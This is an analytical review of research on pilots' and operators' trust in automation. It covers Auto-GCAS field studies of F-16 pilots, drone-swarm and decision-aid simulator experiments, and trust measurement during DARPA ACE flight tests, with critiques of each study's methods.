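These participants had helped develop the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the results too positive. The researchers were not independent either. Joseph Lyons worked for the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which had led the final test programme before production. Mark Skoog worked at the NASA flight research centre that passed the Air Force's funding to the study, and Artemio Cacanindin worked for the Air Force's test organisation. The study probably needed insiders to get access to test pilots, but pilots may be less willing to criticise a system to the organisations that built it.

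### Three years with squadron pilots

The Air Force began fitting Auto-GCAS to its F-16 fleet in September 2014, and AFRL planned a four-year field study of the pilots who would fly with it. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes plans for researchers to visit bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. These pilots were a better test of trust because most had not helped build the system and would fly with it whether or not they had asked for it.

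Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) report the first year's interviews in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. They asked pilots how their opinions of the system had developed, what they understood about it, what stories they had heard and whether it affected their flying. They conclude that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. Reports of lives saved increased trust. Pilots tended to blame faults on hardware, which probably protected their trust in the system's basic design.

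In the same year, 142 operational F-16 pilots answered an online survey about their attitudes to the system and various psychological factors. Trust was related to the pilots' characteristics, what they had learned about the system and their situation. About 12 percent, or roughly 17 pilots, had experienced an activation. The rest had to base their trust on training, other people's accounts and flights on which the system never activated.

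The wider programme sampled about 500 F-16 pilots. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises it year by year. The activation rates in the table appear to be the share of pilots who had experienced an activation.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
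| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

In the first year, many pilots were confused about how Auto-GCAS worked, and early errors made them less certain. Some units flew with it off, and others turned it off for formation flying or when checking another aircraft for battle damage. Describing trust that year as "moderate at best" sounds less favourable than the 2017 paper's account, but the two are compatible because moderate trust may be appropriate for a new system with early faults.

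Lyons calls a student pilot's rescue, captured on video, the tipping point in the second year. By the third year the video had become "kind of legendary". A save involving both a student and an instructor then "sealed the deal". The instructor's involvement may have helped by making it harder to believe that only weak pilots need saving.

Pilots also gained experience from a related function, the Pilot Activated Recovery System (PARS), which performs a recovery when the pilot asks for one. Instructors had pilots use it in training to feel the manoeuvre without first diving toward the ground. Some pilots also used PARS on operations, and Lyons reports that this increased their trust in Auto-GCAS.

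Even in the third year, about two thirds of pilots had never experienced an activation. They learned from other pilots' saves that the system could rescue a pilot, but their own uneventful flights were better evidence that it would not interfere. A pilot who makes hundreds of low passes without an unwanted pull-up learns a good deal about whether the system follows the "do not impede" rule, but almost nothing about whether it would prevent a crash.

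In the second year, concern grew about a new kind of nuisance activation, but trust still rose. Lyons explains that pilots could understand and predict the problem, had some control over it, and knew a fix was coming. Air traffic controllers similarly work with tools whose false alarms they have learned to expect.

This record's main weakness is that Lyons describes trust in words and gives no scores. He also does not say whether the same pilots took part each year. If 77 of the first 142 respondents had trusted the system all along and only those 77 answered in the third year, trust would have become universal without anyone changing their mind. The interviews make this extreme case unlikely, but sceptics dropping out could still explain some of the increase.

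The study also had no comparison group, and the system improved during it as engineers made changes based on the researchers' findings. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the increase in trust came from familiarity, publicity about saves or better software. A long field study can show that trust changed under real danger, which a laboratory study cannot. To explain the change, the Air Force could have introduced the system or a particular training programme to different squadrons at different times, in random order.

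### What test pilots and line pilots had in common

| Factor | Test pilots | Line pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Few false alarms mattered most | Performance was the key driver in year 2 |
| Manoeuvre | Familiar from pilot training | Became familiar through PARS |
| Chevrons | Useful but disputed | Viewed very positively |
| Scepticism | Part of their professional training | Also helped trust develop |
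| Developers | Knew and respected them | Reassured by the testers' reputation |
| Saves | System not yet in service | Stories and videos strongly increased trust |
| Misinformation | Rumours and mistaken identity | Widespread confusion in year 1 |
| Personal need | Some thought only others needed it | Perceived benefits universal by year 3 |

Performance, predictability and scepticism came up in both groups, so they were not limited to people who had helped develop the system. The groups differed mainly in where their evidence came from. Test pilots had experienced the system's reliability directly and could talk to its engineers. Line pilots relied mostly on stories, videos and the testers' reputation, at least at first. Developers who studied only the test pilots would have missed how much a convincing story matters to people who may never see the system act.

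Some of the test pilots' predictions were not properly tested. They thought that younger pilots, whom they called the "Nintendo" generation, would accept automation more readily. They also speculated that pilots from more conformist cultures would rely on it more. Koltai and colleagues wanted to include foreign pilots but could not recruit any, so the speculation about culture is evidence only of what some Americans thought about foreign pilots.

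The worry about bolder flying came up again when Ho and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that the chevrons could change how operational pilots flew. By the third year, pilots were using them in training and operations for strafing, which means firing at ground targets from a low pass. It is unclear whether this is misuse. Pilots are safer if they use the chevrons to break off an attack in time, but using them to fly closer to the ground than before reduces the safety margin that the system was meant to provide. Interviews can't distinguish between these uses, but flight recorders could show whether pilots' minimum heights fell after the system arrived.

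The system's designers aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the crashes in the historical record. If it prevents 98 percent of the crashes that would otherwise happen, bolder flying would bring deaths back to the old level only if pilots got into 50 times as many potentially fatal situations. But the 98 percent estimate is based on past crashes, and pilots who deliberately fly closer to the ground may create situations that differ from those crashes. They would also have no protection when they switched the system off, and by then they might be used to flying lower.

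### Saves, and the move to other aircraft

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated web page, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Defence Blog reports that Lockheed Martin had counted nine aircraft and ten pilots saved by May 2020, when more than 600 Air Force F-16s carried the system. Lockheed Martin's count works out to about 1.6 aircraft saved a year, compared with about 2.6 ground-collision crashes a year between 1992 and 2004. The two rates are close enough to make the claimed saves plausible, although the fleets and missions differed.

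To judge whether pilots' trust is calibrated, researchers need to count the fitted aircraft that hit the ground anyway and the activations that pilots didn't need, as well as the saves. Lyons notes that, before the field study, little was known about activations outside testing.

AFRL says the technology moved to the F-35 in 2019, where it may behave differently. Host, in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, describes a system that first prompts the pilot and takes control if the pilot doesn't respond. If the prompt comes early enough for the pilot to act on it, the argument about reaction times implies that it will sometimes be a nuisance, so F-16 pilots' trust in the system may not carry over to the F-35. Lyons mentions similar studies of F-35 pilots and helicopter crews but gives no results from either.

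Other air forces are now adopting the system. After one of its F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's military asked the US Air Force to speed up the installation of Auto-GCAS, and the two sides began testing new flight software in July, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reports that in December Israel's defence ministry signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit the system to its F-16s. Researchers could use these programmes to check the American test pilots' guesses about national differences, ideally by surveying pilots before the system arrives.

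### What a fixed system can teach about one that learns

Auto-GCAS takes control briefly, for one purpose and with one manoeuvre, but AI agents already fly fighters for much longer. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an agent flew 27 intercepts against a live target over eight flights of the X-62 VISTA, a research aircraft. Stassis's *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (2026) reports that modified F-16s that AI agents can fly have also begun piloted flights and autonomy tests.

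The most transferable part of the Auto-GCAS programme is probably how its engineers measured what pilots would tolerate before they settled the design. Engineers could do the same for an AI agent's minimum distance from the ground or another aircraft. Measuring what pilots would tolerate over an entire intercept would be much harder, because a pilot might object to the agent's route, speed or choice of target. Two good pilots might also disagree about all three, whereas the engineers could describe the right moment to pull up with a single equation.

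Familiar manoeuvres are also harder to provide with an agent that plans, because much of its value may come from tactics that no pilot would have chosen. A pilot watching an unfamiliar tactic cannot easily tell a clever plan from a mistake. Designers could restrict the agent to familiar tactics at first, which would somewhat reduce its performance, and relax the restriction as pilots gain experience.

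Stories about Auto-GCAS built trust because everyone agreed on what the system had done. In one video, an unconscious student's aircraft pulls itself up when it would obviously have crashed otherwise. An AI agent is harder to judge from the outcome of a simulated fight, because the human pilot might also have won a fight that the agent won, and a losing plan may still have been the best one available. Pilots would need many comparable trials to judge the agent, and a few memorable videos could easily mislead them.

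Updates are the hardest problem. Pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS grew over three years while its purpose and manoeuvre stayed the same, and engineers could tell pilots which nuisance they were fixing. Retraining a learned system to remove one fault may change its behaviour in other situations, in ways its developers cannot fully list. Repeating a fixed set of test flights after each update and telling pilots which results had changed would give them some basis for deciding how far to keep trusting the system.

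## Simulator experiments with professionals

In a simulator, unlike in the Auto-GCAS field study, researchers can change one thing and hold the rest constant. They can also make a machine fail whenever they like without hurting anyone.

In most of these experiments, the researchers decide how often the system will be right, for example 90 percent of the time in some missions and 70 percent in others, and script its mistakes. The professionals practise on the simulator, then work with the system without knowing when it will fail. Software logs what they do, and they rate their trust during the mission or just after it. The researchers use the ratings to see whether trust drops when reliability drops, and the logs to see whether behaviour changes too.

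The system in these experiments often contains no real AI. In one experiment with an F-16 simulator, a researcher at a control station set the accuracy of the machine's advice by hand. Planting errors this way lets researchers measure resolution.

Researchers can give both versions of a system to every participant or each version to a different group. Having every pilot use both versions keeps a few unusually trusting people from distorting the result, which matters when there are only a dozen pilots. But a bad first mission can affect how pilots rate the next one, so researchers vary which version comes first.

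### Whether one bad drone spoils the rest

The pull-down effect occurs when people lose trust in reliable machines because another machine in the same group has failed. For example, a pilot with four drones may trust three of them less after the fourth malfunctions. Keller and Rice described the effect in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), and most of the evidence since then has come from student participants.

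Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, review research on how one faulty automated aid affects trust in the others. In simulations where automated aids monitored aircraft gauges, people lost the most trust in the faulty aid but also some trust in the accurate ones. Trust in the reliable machines still fell when one team gave four drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes, and when another gave feedback on each component separately. This loss of trust also makes people respond more slowly and waste time checking machines that work. However, in two studies from the early 1990s, operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant lost trust only in the subsystem that failed.

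Joseph Lyons, who had also worked on the Auto-GCAS studies, tested the effect on thirteen fighter pilots, some of them retired (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*). Each pilot flew six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator with four simulated collaborative combat aircraft. In two scenarios all four drones performed perfectly, and in each of the other four, one drone made an error.

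In Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, the faulty drone lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report this within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot picked one drone to attack an important ground target. The pilot also rated trust and workload on seven-point scales.

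Each pilot saw 24 drones: 4 that failed, 12 reliable ones that flew beside a faulty one, and 8 in groups where nothing went wrong. The pull-down effect would make pilots trust the 12 less than the 8. Lyons and his colleagues found no significant loss of trust in the reliable drones, but the pilots found the faulty drones more demanding to work with.

Expertise may have protected the pilots from the effect, but the task could explain the result just as well, because no students flew the same scenarios. The fault was mild and brief, and the pilots always learned which drone was responsible. A drone that attacked the wrong target would have been a harsher test.

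Students don't always show the effect either. Lopez and colleagues had 82 students control the lights in a simulated smart home with four rooms. The automation worked perfectly in every room at first, then its reliability fell to 60 percent in one room. When a single voice assistant ran all the rooms, the students' trust changed for every room. When each room had an assistant with its own name and voice, trust fell only for the faulty room. So people without expertise can judge machines separately when each machine has its own identity.

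Lyons's team tried something similar by calling some drones "SNAKE" and others "LION" and suggesting that the two types had different capabilities. The names made no difference, which surprised Lyons. He thought the scenario might have given pilots too little reason to care which type they had. There was also hardly any pull-down that the names could have prevented.

An average of thirteen pilots may also hide opposite reactions. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chung and Yang in which people evaluated one AI agent in the presence of another. People's trust in one agent moved towards their trust in the other more often than it moved away, and some people showed neither bias. If five of the thirteen pilots had lowered their trust in the reliable drones by one point, four had raised it by one point and four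 had not changed it, the average would have fallen by only 0.08 points, even though more than a third of the pilots had shown a pull-down effect. Publishing each pilot's ratings would show whether opposite reactions cancelled out in this way.

Researchers usually treat the pull-down effect as a bias, but it can be sound reasoning when machines share software. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the latest update contains a fault that makes every drone fail on half its missions. Without the fault, each drone fails on 2 percent. Before take-off, the chance that any given drone will fail is

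0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.068

If one drone fails, the chance that the update is faulty rises to 0.05 / 0.068, or about 74 percent. The probability that a second drone will fail is then about 0.74 × 0.50 + 0.26 × 0.02 ≈ 0.37, more than five times as high as before the first failure, so a pilot who trusted the other three as much as before would be making a mistake. In the experiment only one drone ever failed per scenario, so it was right to keep trusting the others, but a real squadron would need to know which parts its drones have in common.

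One machine's failures give people less reason to distrust other machines when the machines are unrelated. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a "one bad apple" experiment in which one algorithm's poor predictions made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. The robots in a swarm, by contrast, are closely linked, because each steers by its neighbours. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024), an online study that Lyons co-wrote, found that people were less willing to rely on a swarm as more of it degraded, even after accounting for how many targets it found. Participants rated the swarm as a whole, so this result doesn't contradict the one from the fighter pilots.

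### When a worse system is trusted just as much

*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2021) reports a failed attempt to develop a standard way of raising and lowering trust for later studies of fatigue. The method relied on people trusting a system less if it made three times as many mistakes.

Twenty-two Army drone operators each flew a one-hour mission in the Army's simulator for its Gray Eagle and Shadow drones. Their main job was to search a crowded civilian area for an important target. They were also testing a new system that alerted them to enemy armoured vehicles, and had to check each alert and report whether the vehicle was there. The alerts were correct 90 percent of the time for half the operators and 70 percent of the time for the other half. All the errors were false alarms.

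Based on earlier experiments, the team expected trust to differ between the groups by about one standard deviation. They found a difference of less than 0.2 standard deviations, which was not significant on either of their two trust questionnaires. For one questionnaire, the Jian checklist, the report gives a *t* statistic (the difference between the averages divided by its standard error) of 3.0 and a *p* value of 0.77. These cannot both be right, because a *t* of 3.0 would be highly significant. A *t* of 0.30 fits the *p* value. With 11 people per group, it implies a difference of 0.30 × √(2/11) ≈ 0.13 standard deviations, which also fits the rest of the report.

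The groups did differ on two individual questions. Operators with the better system agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently and that, when unsure, they believed it rather than themselves. This is weak evidence because, with so many questions, a couple may differ by chance, and the team used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance.

Fatigue may have mattered. The operators had started their day at about 5.30 in the morning, and most arrived at the laboratory around 6 in the evening. In a further analysis, the most tired operators distinguished most sharply between the good system and the bad one, although one might expect tired people to rely on any automation available. But this analysis split 22 people among six combinations of system and fatigue, fewer than four each on average, and its fatigue categories did not cover scores between 2 and 3. The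 result is therefore little more than a reason to run another study.

The simplest explanation for the main result is probably that false alarms caused these operators little trouble. They had to check every alert anyway, and somebody else was managing the aircraft. In ten alerts, the worse system would have produced three false alarms and the better system one, a difference that is easy to overlook while searching a crowd. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* found something similar with another target-recognition aid. Changing the aid's false-alarm rate while keeping its overall reliability constant did not affect trust, but people trusted the aid more when they were told the rate.

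Ranes and colleagues tested seventeen Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flying hours. The aviators also used automation about equally at these two levels of reliability. The researchers suggest that both levels may have seemed "good enough". They do not report whether trust ratings differed between the levels, so it is unclear whether the aviators failed to notice the change or noticed it and kept using the automation as before.

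The aviators may have been right to keep using the automation. An aviator's score rose by about one point for every additional 10 percent of the time that the automation was on. If a mediocre automated system does a task better than an aviator who is busy with three other tasks, the aviator should use it all the time, and improving the system won't change how much they use it. Equal use of the two systems is evidence of poor calibration only if the worse one was bad enough to be worth switching off.

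The aviators' perceived workload, however, was no lower when they used automation more. Ranes and colleagues think the aviators kept monitoring it. Aviators also tended to leave automation on longer when they had turned it on without a prompt. The prompts appeared when performance slipped, which may help explain why average workload ratings were higher when aviators followed a prompt (20.8) than when they ignored one (15.9).

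Aviators who were more inclined to trust technology also gave the automation higher trust ratings after using it. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.047), and neither measure predicted what the aviators did. Other studies measured trust more than once per trial.

### Recording trust as it changes

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put a trust scale from 1 to 5 on a tablet in the cockpit of an F-16 simulator. Participants could tap a number whenever they liked, and the scale blinked after 45 seconds without a tap. Fourteen participants were military pilots and fourteen had little or no flying experience. Each flew four missions of up to 15 minutes, directing four drones against enemy air defences.

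Every mission had five radar tracks, some real targets and some decoys. The system combined the drones' sensor readings into a confidence score for each track and recommended attacking if the score was above 80 percent. Sometimes the scores were deliberately misleading. Participants could check a score by opening the individual drones' readings, and after each decision they received a report on whether they had been right.

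Average trust was 3.82 in missions where the system began with accurate recommendations and 2.37 in those where it began with misleading ones, whether or not its accuracy later changed. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored trust for the rest of a mission. Trust in missions with three good recommendations followed by two bad ones did not differ significantly from trust in missions where all five were good.

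The paper describes its third mission inconsistently. According to the results section, the mission began well and ended badly, but according to the table in the method section, all five of its recommendations were misleading. If the table were right, participants would have placed about as much trust in a system that was always wrong as in one that was always right. The table is probably the mistake, because participants also identified the tracks accurately in that mission, but the conclusion about first impressions depends on which description is correct.

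Scielzo and Lin also gave more weight to ratings that came soon after a report on a decision. This makes the measure sensitive to the system's errors, but the ratings may partly capture irritation at having just attacked a decoy. The main comparison uses the average rating for each mission, which discards much of the advantage of collecting ratings continuously. Plotting trust just before and just after the system's accuracy changed would be more informative.

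The paper does not compare pilots' and novices' trust during the missions, or how often each group followed the recommendations. Both groups flew the same missions, so these comparisons could have shown whether expertise affects trust. Pilots had a higher general propensity to trust technology (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5), but they were also 17 years older on average, so the difference could be due to age or generation. In comments at the end, pilots were more positive about the drones, while expressions of distrust were spread similarly across both groups.

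Asking people about their trust every 45 seconds may also change it, by reminding them that the system might fail. A second approach is to estimate trust from what people do as well as what they say. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a testbed that does this for a chatbot. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, and after each answer they accepted or rejected it and gave four ratings. The software turned these into a degree of belief *b* that the chatbot was trustworthy and a degree of uncertainty *u*. It then estimated trust as

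H = b + a·u

where *a* is the trust it assumes in the absence of evidence. Accepting or rejecting the answer carried about 85 percent of the weight.

The testbed also keeps an estimate M of how trustworthy the chatbot is. A hidden observer sometimes planted flaws in the chatbot's answers or had them corrected. Recording a flaw lowered M, and recording a correction raised it. If H and M differed by more than a small threshold (0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task), the software classified the person as overtrusting or undertrusting and displayed a warning.

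One participant with no legal background started with H at 0.658 and M at 0.925, a gap of −0.267. H had risen to 0.876 by the time a planted flaw lowered M to 0.492, and the gap jumped to +0.384. After the participant rated the flawed answer, H fell to 0.650 and the gap shrank to +0.158. Much of the jump was an artefact, because the software updates M before the person sees the answer and H only afterwards.

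A live measure of calibration would be very useful, but this one is not ready yet. M starts at the language model's score on a general benchmark, so the software classed every participant as undertrusting before the chatbot had answered anything. After that, M depends on the observer's judgement and on constants that nobody has validated. The approach might work better in a flight simulator, where the researchers script the errors and know the system's true reliability. Warnings alone also had little effect on overtrusting participants, whose estimated trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases.

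### Expertise and wrong advice

In medicine, researchers can test more directly whether experts resist bad advice, because they can compare a doctor's answer with the correct one. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test cases. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists got about 20 percent right, the moderately experienced 25 percent and the very experienced 46 percent.

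Experience clearly helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. Part of the drop in accuracy may have other causes. Correct advice presumably raised the scores used for comparison, and some of the cases with wrong advice may have been hard for the radiologists anyway.

The CRiDiT study also compared experts with novices, though it counted graduates or professionals with at least two years of experience as experts. Estimated trust did not change in 16 of the 25 cases where the observer made the chatbot's output worse, and this was true of both experts and novices. In the financial tasks, the software classed novices as overtrusting in 20 of 27 steps and experts in 6 of 18. In the hiring tasks, it classed experts as overtrusting more often, in 15 of 34 steps compared with 5 of 15 for novices. Each of these groups had only two or three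 people, so one credulous person could account for either result.

Expertise probably helps when experts have enough information to form their own opinion before seeing the machine's. A radiologist can look at the mammogram, but a fighter pilot who sees a confidence score of 85 percent has only sensor readings to check, and perhaps only a few seconds to check them. The radiologists' results may therefore overstate how much expertise would help pilots. An experiment could test this by giving pilots different amounts of time to check misleading scores.

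### Is the gap between stated trust and behaviour real?

Ranes and colleagues conclude that there is a "belief-behavior gap" and that researchers should not rely on questionnaires to predict what aviators will do. Other results are mixed. The table lists those from the F-16 simulator and from *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, an experiment with an alarm system.

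| Experiment | Stated trust | Behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army aviators | Questionnaire after each trial | Time with automation on | No significant link |
| F-16 simulator | Ratings during the mission | Following recommendations | No significant link |
| F-16 simulator | Questionnaire after each mission | Following recommendations | 0.48 |
| Alarm system | Rating after training | Relying on "let pass" cues | 0.31 |
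| Alarm system | Rating after training | Complying with the system | No significant link |

The 0.48 correlation is weaker evidence of trust's influence on behaviour than it looks. When the system gave good advice, participants both trusted it more and followed it more often, which would produce a correlation across missions even if trust had no influence on what they did. To test for that influence, Scielzo and Lin would need to compare people who flew the same mission. The 0.31 figure partly avoids this problem because participants rated their trust before the behaviour that the ratings predicted.

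There are good reasons to suspect that weak measures exaggerate the gap. Random error in either measure shrinks the correlation between them, according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

where reliability means consistency, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, but that what an aviator does in one five-minute trial is a poor guide to what they do in the next, with a reliability of 0.4. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as 0.5 × √0.36 = 0.3, and a study of seventeen people would usually miss it.

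The questions may also be too general. Ranes and colleagues asked about the automation as a whole, then tried to predict whether an aviator would hand over a particular task at a particular moment. *Understanding Is Key* found that railway signallers' overall trust in their route-setting automation was neutral, but they agreed that it worked well when trains were running normally and strongly disagreed that it worked well during disruption. They also kept it switched on. Questions about each situation might predict their behaviour far better than the overall rating, which would predict almost nothing.

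Still, better questionnaires would probably not close the gap between reported trust and behavior. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* notes that people tend to depend on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Two pilots who trust a system equally can therefore behave differently if one is more confident of flying well without it. The smart-home result is also hard to attribute to a small sample. With a single voice assistant, the students' trust ratings changed for all four rooms, but they reduced their use of the automation only in the faulty one. They had evidently become unsure about the other rooms but didn't think it was worth doing the work there by hand.

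So the gap is probably real, as Lee and See's theory predicts, but smaller than the aviators' results suggest. Researchers could learn more by asking operators about one task at a time, just before they decide whether to hand it over, and by also asking about their self-confidence.

### What a simulator leaves out

Simulators most obviously leave out danger, and with it the vulnerability that trust requires. The drone operators each received a $100 gift card for taking part, whether or not they believed a false alarm. It is hard to say which way the lack of danger biases the results, because pilots in real danger might check a machine more carefully, or they might be so overloaded that they let it do more.

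Simulated systems also fail far more often than most aircraft systems that reach service. Researchers need to observe errors within an hour or two, so they build systems that are wrong 10% or even 30% of the time. A pilot whose system fails once in several thousand flights must instead stay alert through years without a failure, and none of these experiments could show whether pilots would manage this.

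The participants were also unusually well placed to notice mistakes. Lyons's pilots were told to watch for drones that misbehaved, and the people in the F-16 simulator learned the correct answer after every decision. In a war, a pilot may never find out whether the target was a decoy. Trust based on prompt feedback is likely to be better calibrated than trust formed in combat.

Simulators are more dependable for comparing conditions than for measuring absolute levels of trust. If pilots prefer one display to another in a simulator, they will probably still prefer it in the air, but an average trust rating of 3.82 out of 5 may not carry over at all. In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, Mark Jbeily, a Navy tactics instructor, argues that pilots will have to gain trust in drones by flying with them. This is reasonable, but pilots who learned only from real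 flights would mostly see the drones succeed. A simulator is the only place they can safely watch a wingman fail repeatedly and learn how well they notice its failures.

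## Measuring trust in real flight

A flight test can put a pilot in real danger, which a simulator cannot, but a pilot in a dogfight is too busy to rate their trust on a tablet. Researchers therefore record signals such as where the pilot looks, when they take over from the machine and how fast their heart beats. These signals are evidence of trust only if the researchers are right about what caused them.

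Much of this work comes from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme started in 2019 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Its goal is a fighter in which an AI agent does the manoeuvring while the human pilot manages the wider battle. In 2020 an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator, but that did not mean pilots would let an agent fly them in real combat. The programme therefore also set out to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" human trust, according to DARPA's *ACE*. Patrick Highland, an Air Force officer who worked on the trust research, describes the pilot of such an aircraft as "putting his or her life in the hands of an AI algorithm" in Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*.

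### Gaze and takeovers in a training jet

The trust flights used L-29s, two-seat training jets at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. An AI generated the control inputs, and a safety pilot in the front seat carried them out, so that the AI appeared to be flying. The test pilot in the back seat watched the AI while working on battle-management tasks, and cockpit sensors recorded the test pilot's physiological responses.

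Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* describes two of the measures. One was time per disengagement, which the programme's manager compared to the "miles per disengagement" used for self-driving cars. For the other, researchers tracked the pilot's head and eyes and compared the time spent looking out of the window, to check on the autonomy, with the time spent on the battle-management task. They interpreted less checking as more trust.

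This interpretation is plausible, but a heavier workload can produce the same signal. Suppose a pilot spends 20 seconds of each minute looking outside and the rest on the task. If the task gets harder, the pilot may look outside for only 10 seconds. The pilot then spends half as much time checking, but may trust the agent no more than before.

The other signals are ambiguous too:

| Signal | Usual interpretation | Other possible causes |
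|---|---|---|
| Looking at the autonomy less | More trust | Heavy workload, fatigue |
| Keeping a hand near the controls | Less trust | Habit, a risky phase of flight |
| Taking over | Less trust | A real mistake by the machine, impatience |
| Faster heartbeat | Less trust | Fear of the manoeuvre, G-forces, hard work |

Another problem with time per disengagement is that it depends on the agent as well as the pilot. Suppose an agent makes two dangerous mistakes in an hour. One pilot takes over only for those mistakes, while another misses both and takes over twice when nothing is wrong. Both score 30 minutes per disengagement, but the first pilot's trust has excellent resolution and the second's is dangerous.

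In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) had nine pilots each monitor an autonomous agent through nine short combat scenarios in live flight while doing a mission-management task. To measure trust in real time, the researchers combined takeovers, how much the pilots cross-checked the agent, and mental workload. They validated these indicators against conventional trust ratings, but left it to future work to distinguish appropriate trust from overtrust and undertrust.

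A pilot's workload can be a sign of trust, because a pilot who distrusts the agent has to watch it as well as do the other job, but workload also rises when the fight is difficult. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) examines which features of a dogfight drive the pilot's workload while an AI flies, including the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the information on the pilot's displays. Researchers could use results like these to compare pilots at the same point in a fight, where a difference in workload is more likely to reflect their attitude to the agent.

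The safety pilot in the front seat was another possible source of confusion in the L-29 flights. A test pilot who calmly ignored the manoeuvres might have trusted the AI, or might have trusted the safety pilot to refuse a dangerous command. Researchers could separate the two by flying the same manoeuvres again after telling the test pilot that the safety pilot was choosing them.

### Higher trust and better trust

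Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tried to change pilots' trust as well as measure it. Their starting problem is that a pilot has to divide attention between monitoring the autonomy for safety and doing everything else. Participants flew live combat manoeuvres with agents that only appeared to control the aircraft, and completed non-flying tasks related to the fight. They did this with and without a new "attention calibration system". The researchers recorded gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust.

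With the system on, the pilots performed their tasks better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload. This is useful to cockpit designers, but it doesn't show that the pilots' trust was better calibrated. They would also have done better at their other tasks, with less effort, if the system had only made them comfortable ignoring the autonomy. Whether ignoring it would be a good thing depends on how well the agent flies.

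Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a presentation on related work by the company SoarTech, gives a definition that makes this precise. It uses three probabilities:

- *P*auto is the probability that the agent will succeed at a task.
- *P*man is the probability that the pilot would succeed by hand.
- *P*trust is the pilot's estimate of *P*auto.

A pilot overtrusts if *P*trust > *P*man but *P*man > *P*auto, meaning they think the agent is better than they are when it is actually worse. Undertrust is the reverse.

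Suppose a pilot would succeed 70 percent of the time, and a new display raises their estimate of the agent from 65 to 75 percent. The same increase in trust can be harmful or helpful:

| Agent's true success rate | Pilot's estimate is 65% | Pilot's estimate is 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Rightly prefers to fly by hand | Overtrust |
| 80% | Undertrust | Rightly prefers the agent |

This definition is more lenient than the usual idea of calibration. A pilot who believed the 80 percent agent succeeded 99 percent of the time would not count as overtrusting, because letting it fly would still be the right choice. But that pilot might stop watching for the one attempt in five that fails.

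Taylor notes that calibrating trust sometimes means prompting the pilot to trust the system less. SoarTech built a virtual-reality cockpit with displays that could do this. One showed whether the agent rated its position as offensive, neutral or defensive, and another estimated its chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Pilots found the position display useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute, and Taylor notes that the estimate is useful only if it is reliable. A misleading one could easily make calibration worse.

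A good test of Smith and Schnell's system would be to have the agent appear to make planned mistakes and see whether pilots noticed them sooner with the system on. This should be reasonably safe if a human is available to fly the L-29, as in the earlier trials. If pilots trusted the agent more overall but caught its mistakes faster, their attention and probably their trust would be better calibrated.

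Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* describes comparing pilots' trust with the agent's capabilities as ACE's next step. By December 2022, AI agents were flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in January 2023 the programme held a trust event in simulators. It planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The agents flew somewhat differently in the real aircraft than in simulation, so trust that was well calibrated in a simulator might have needed adjusting in the air.

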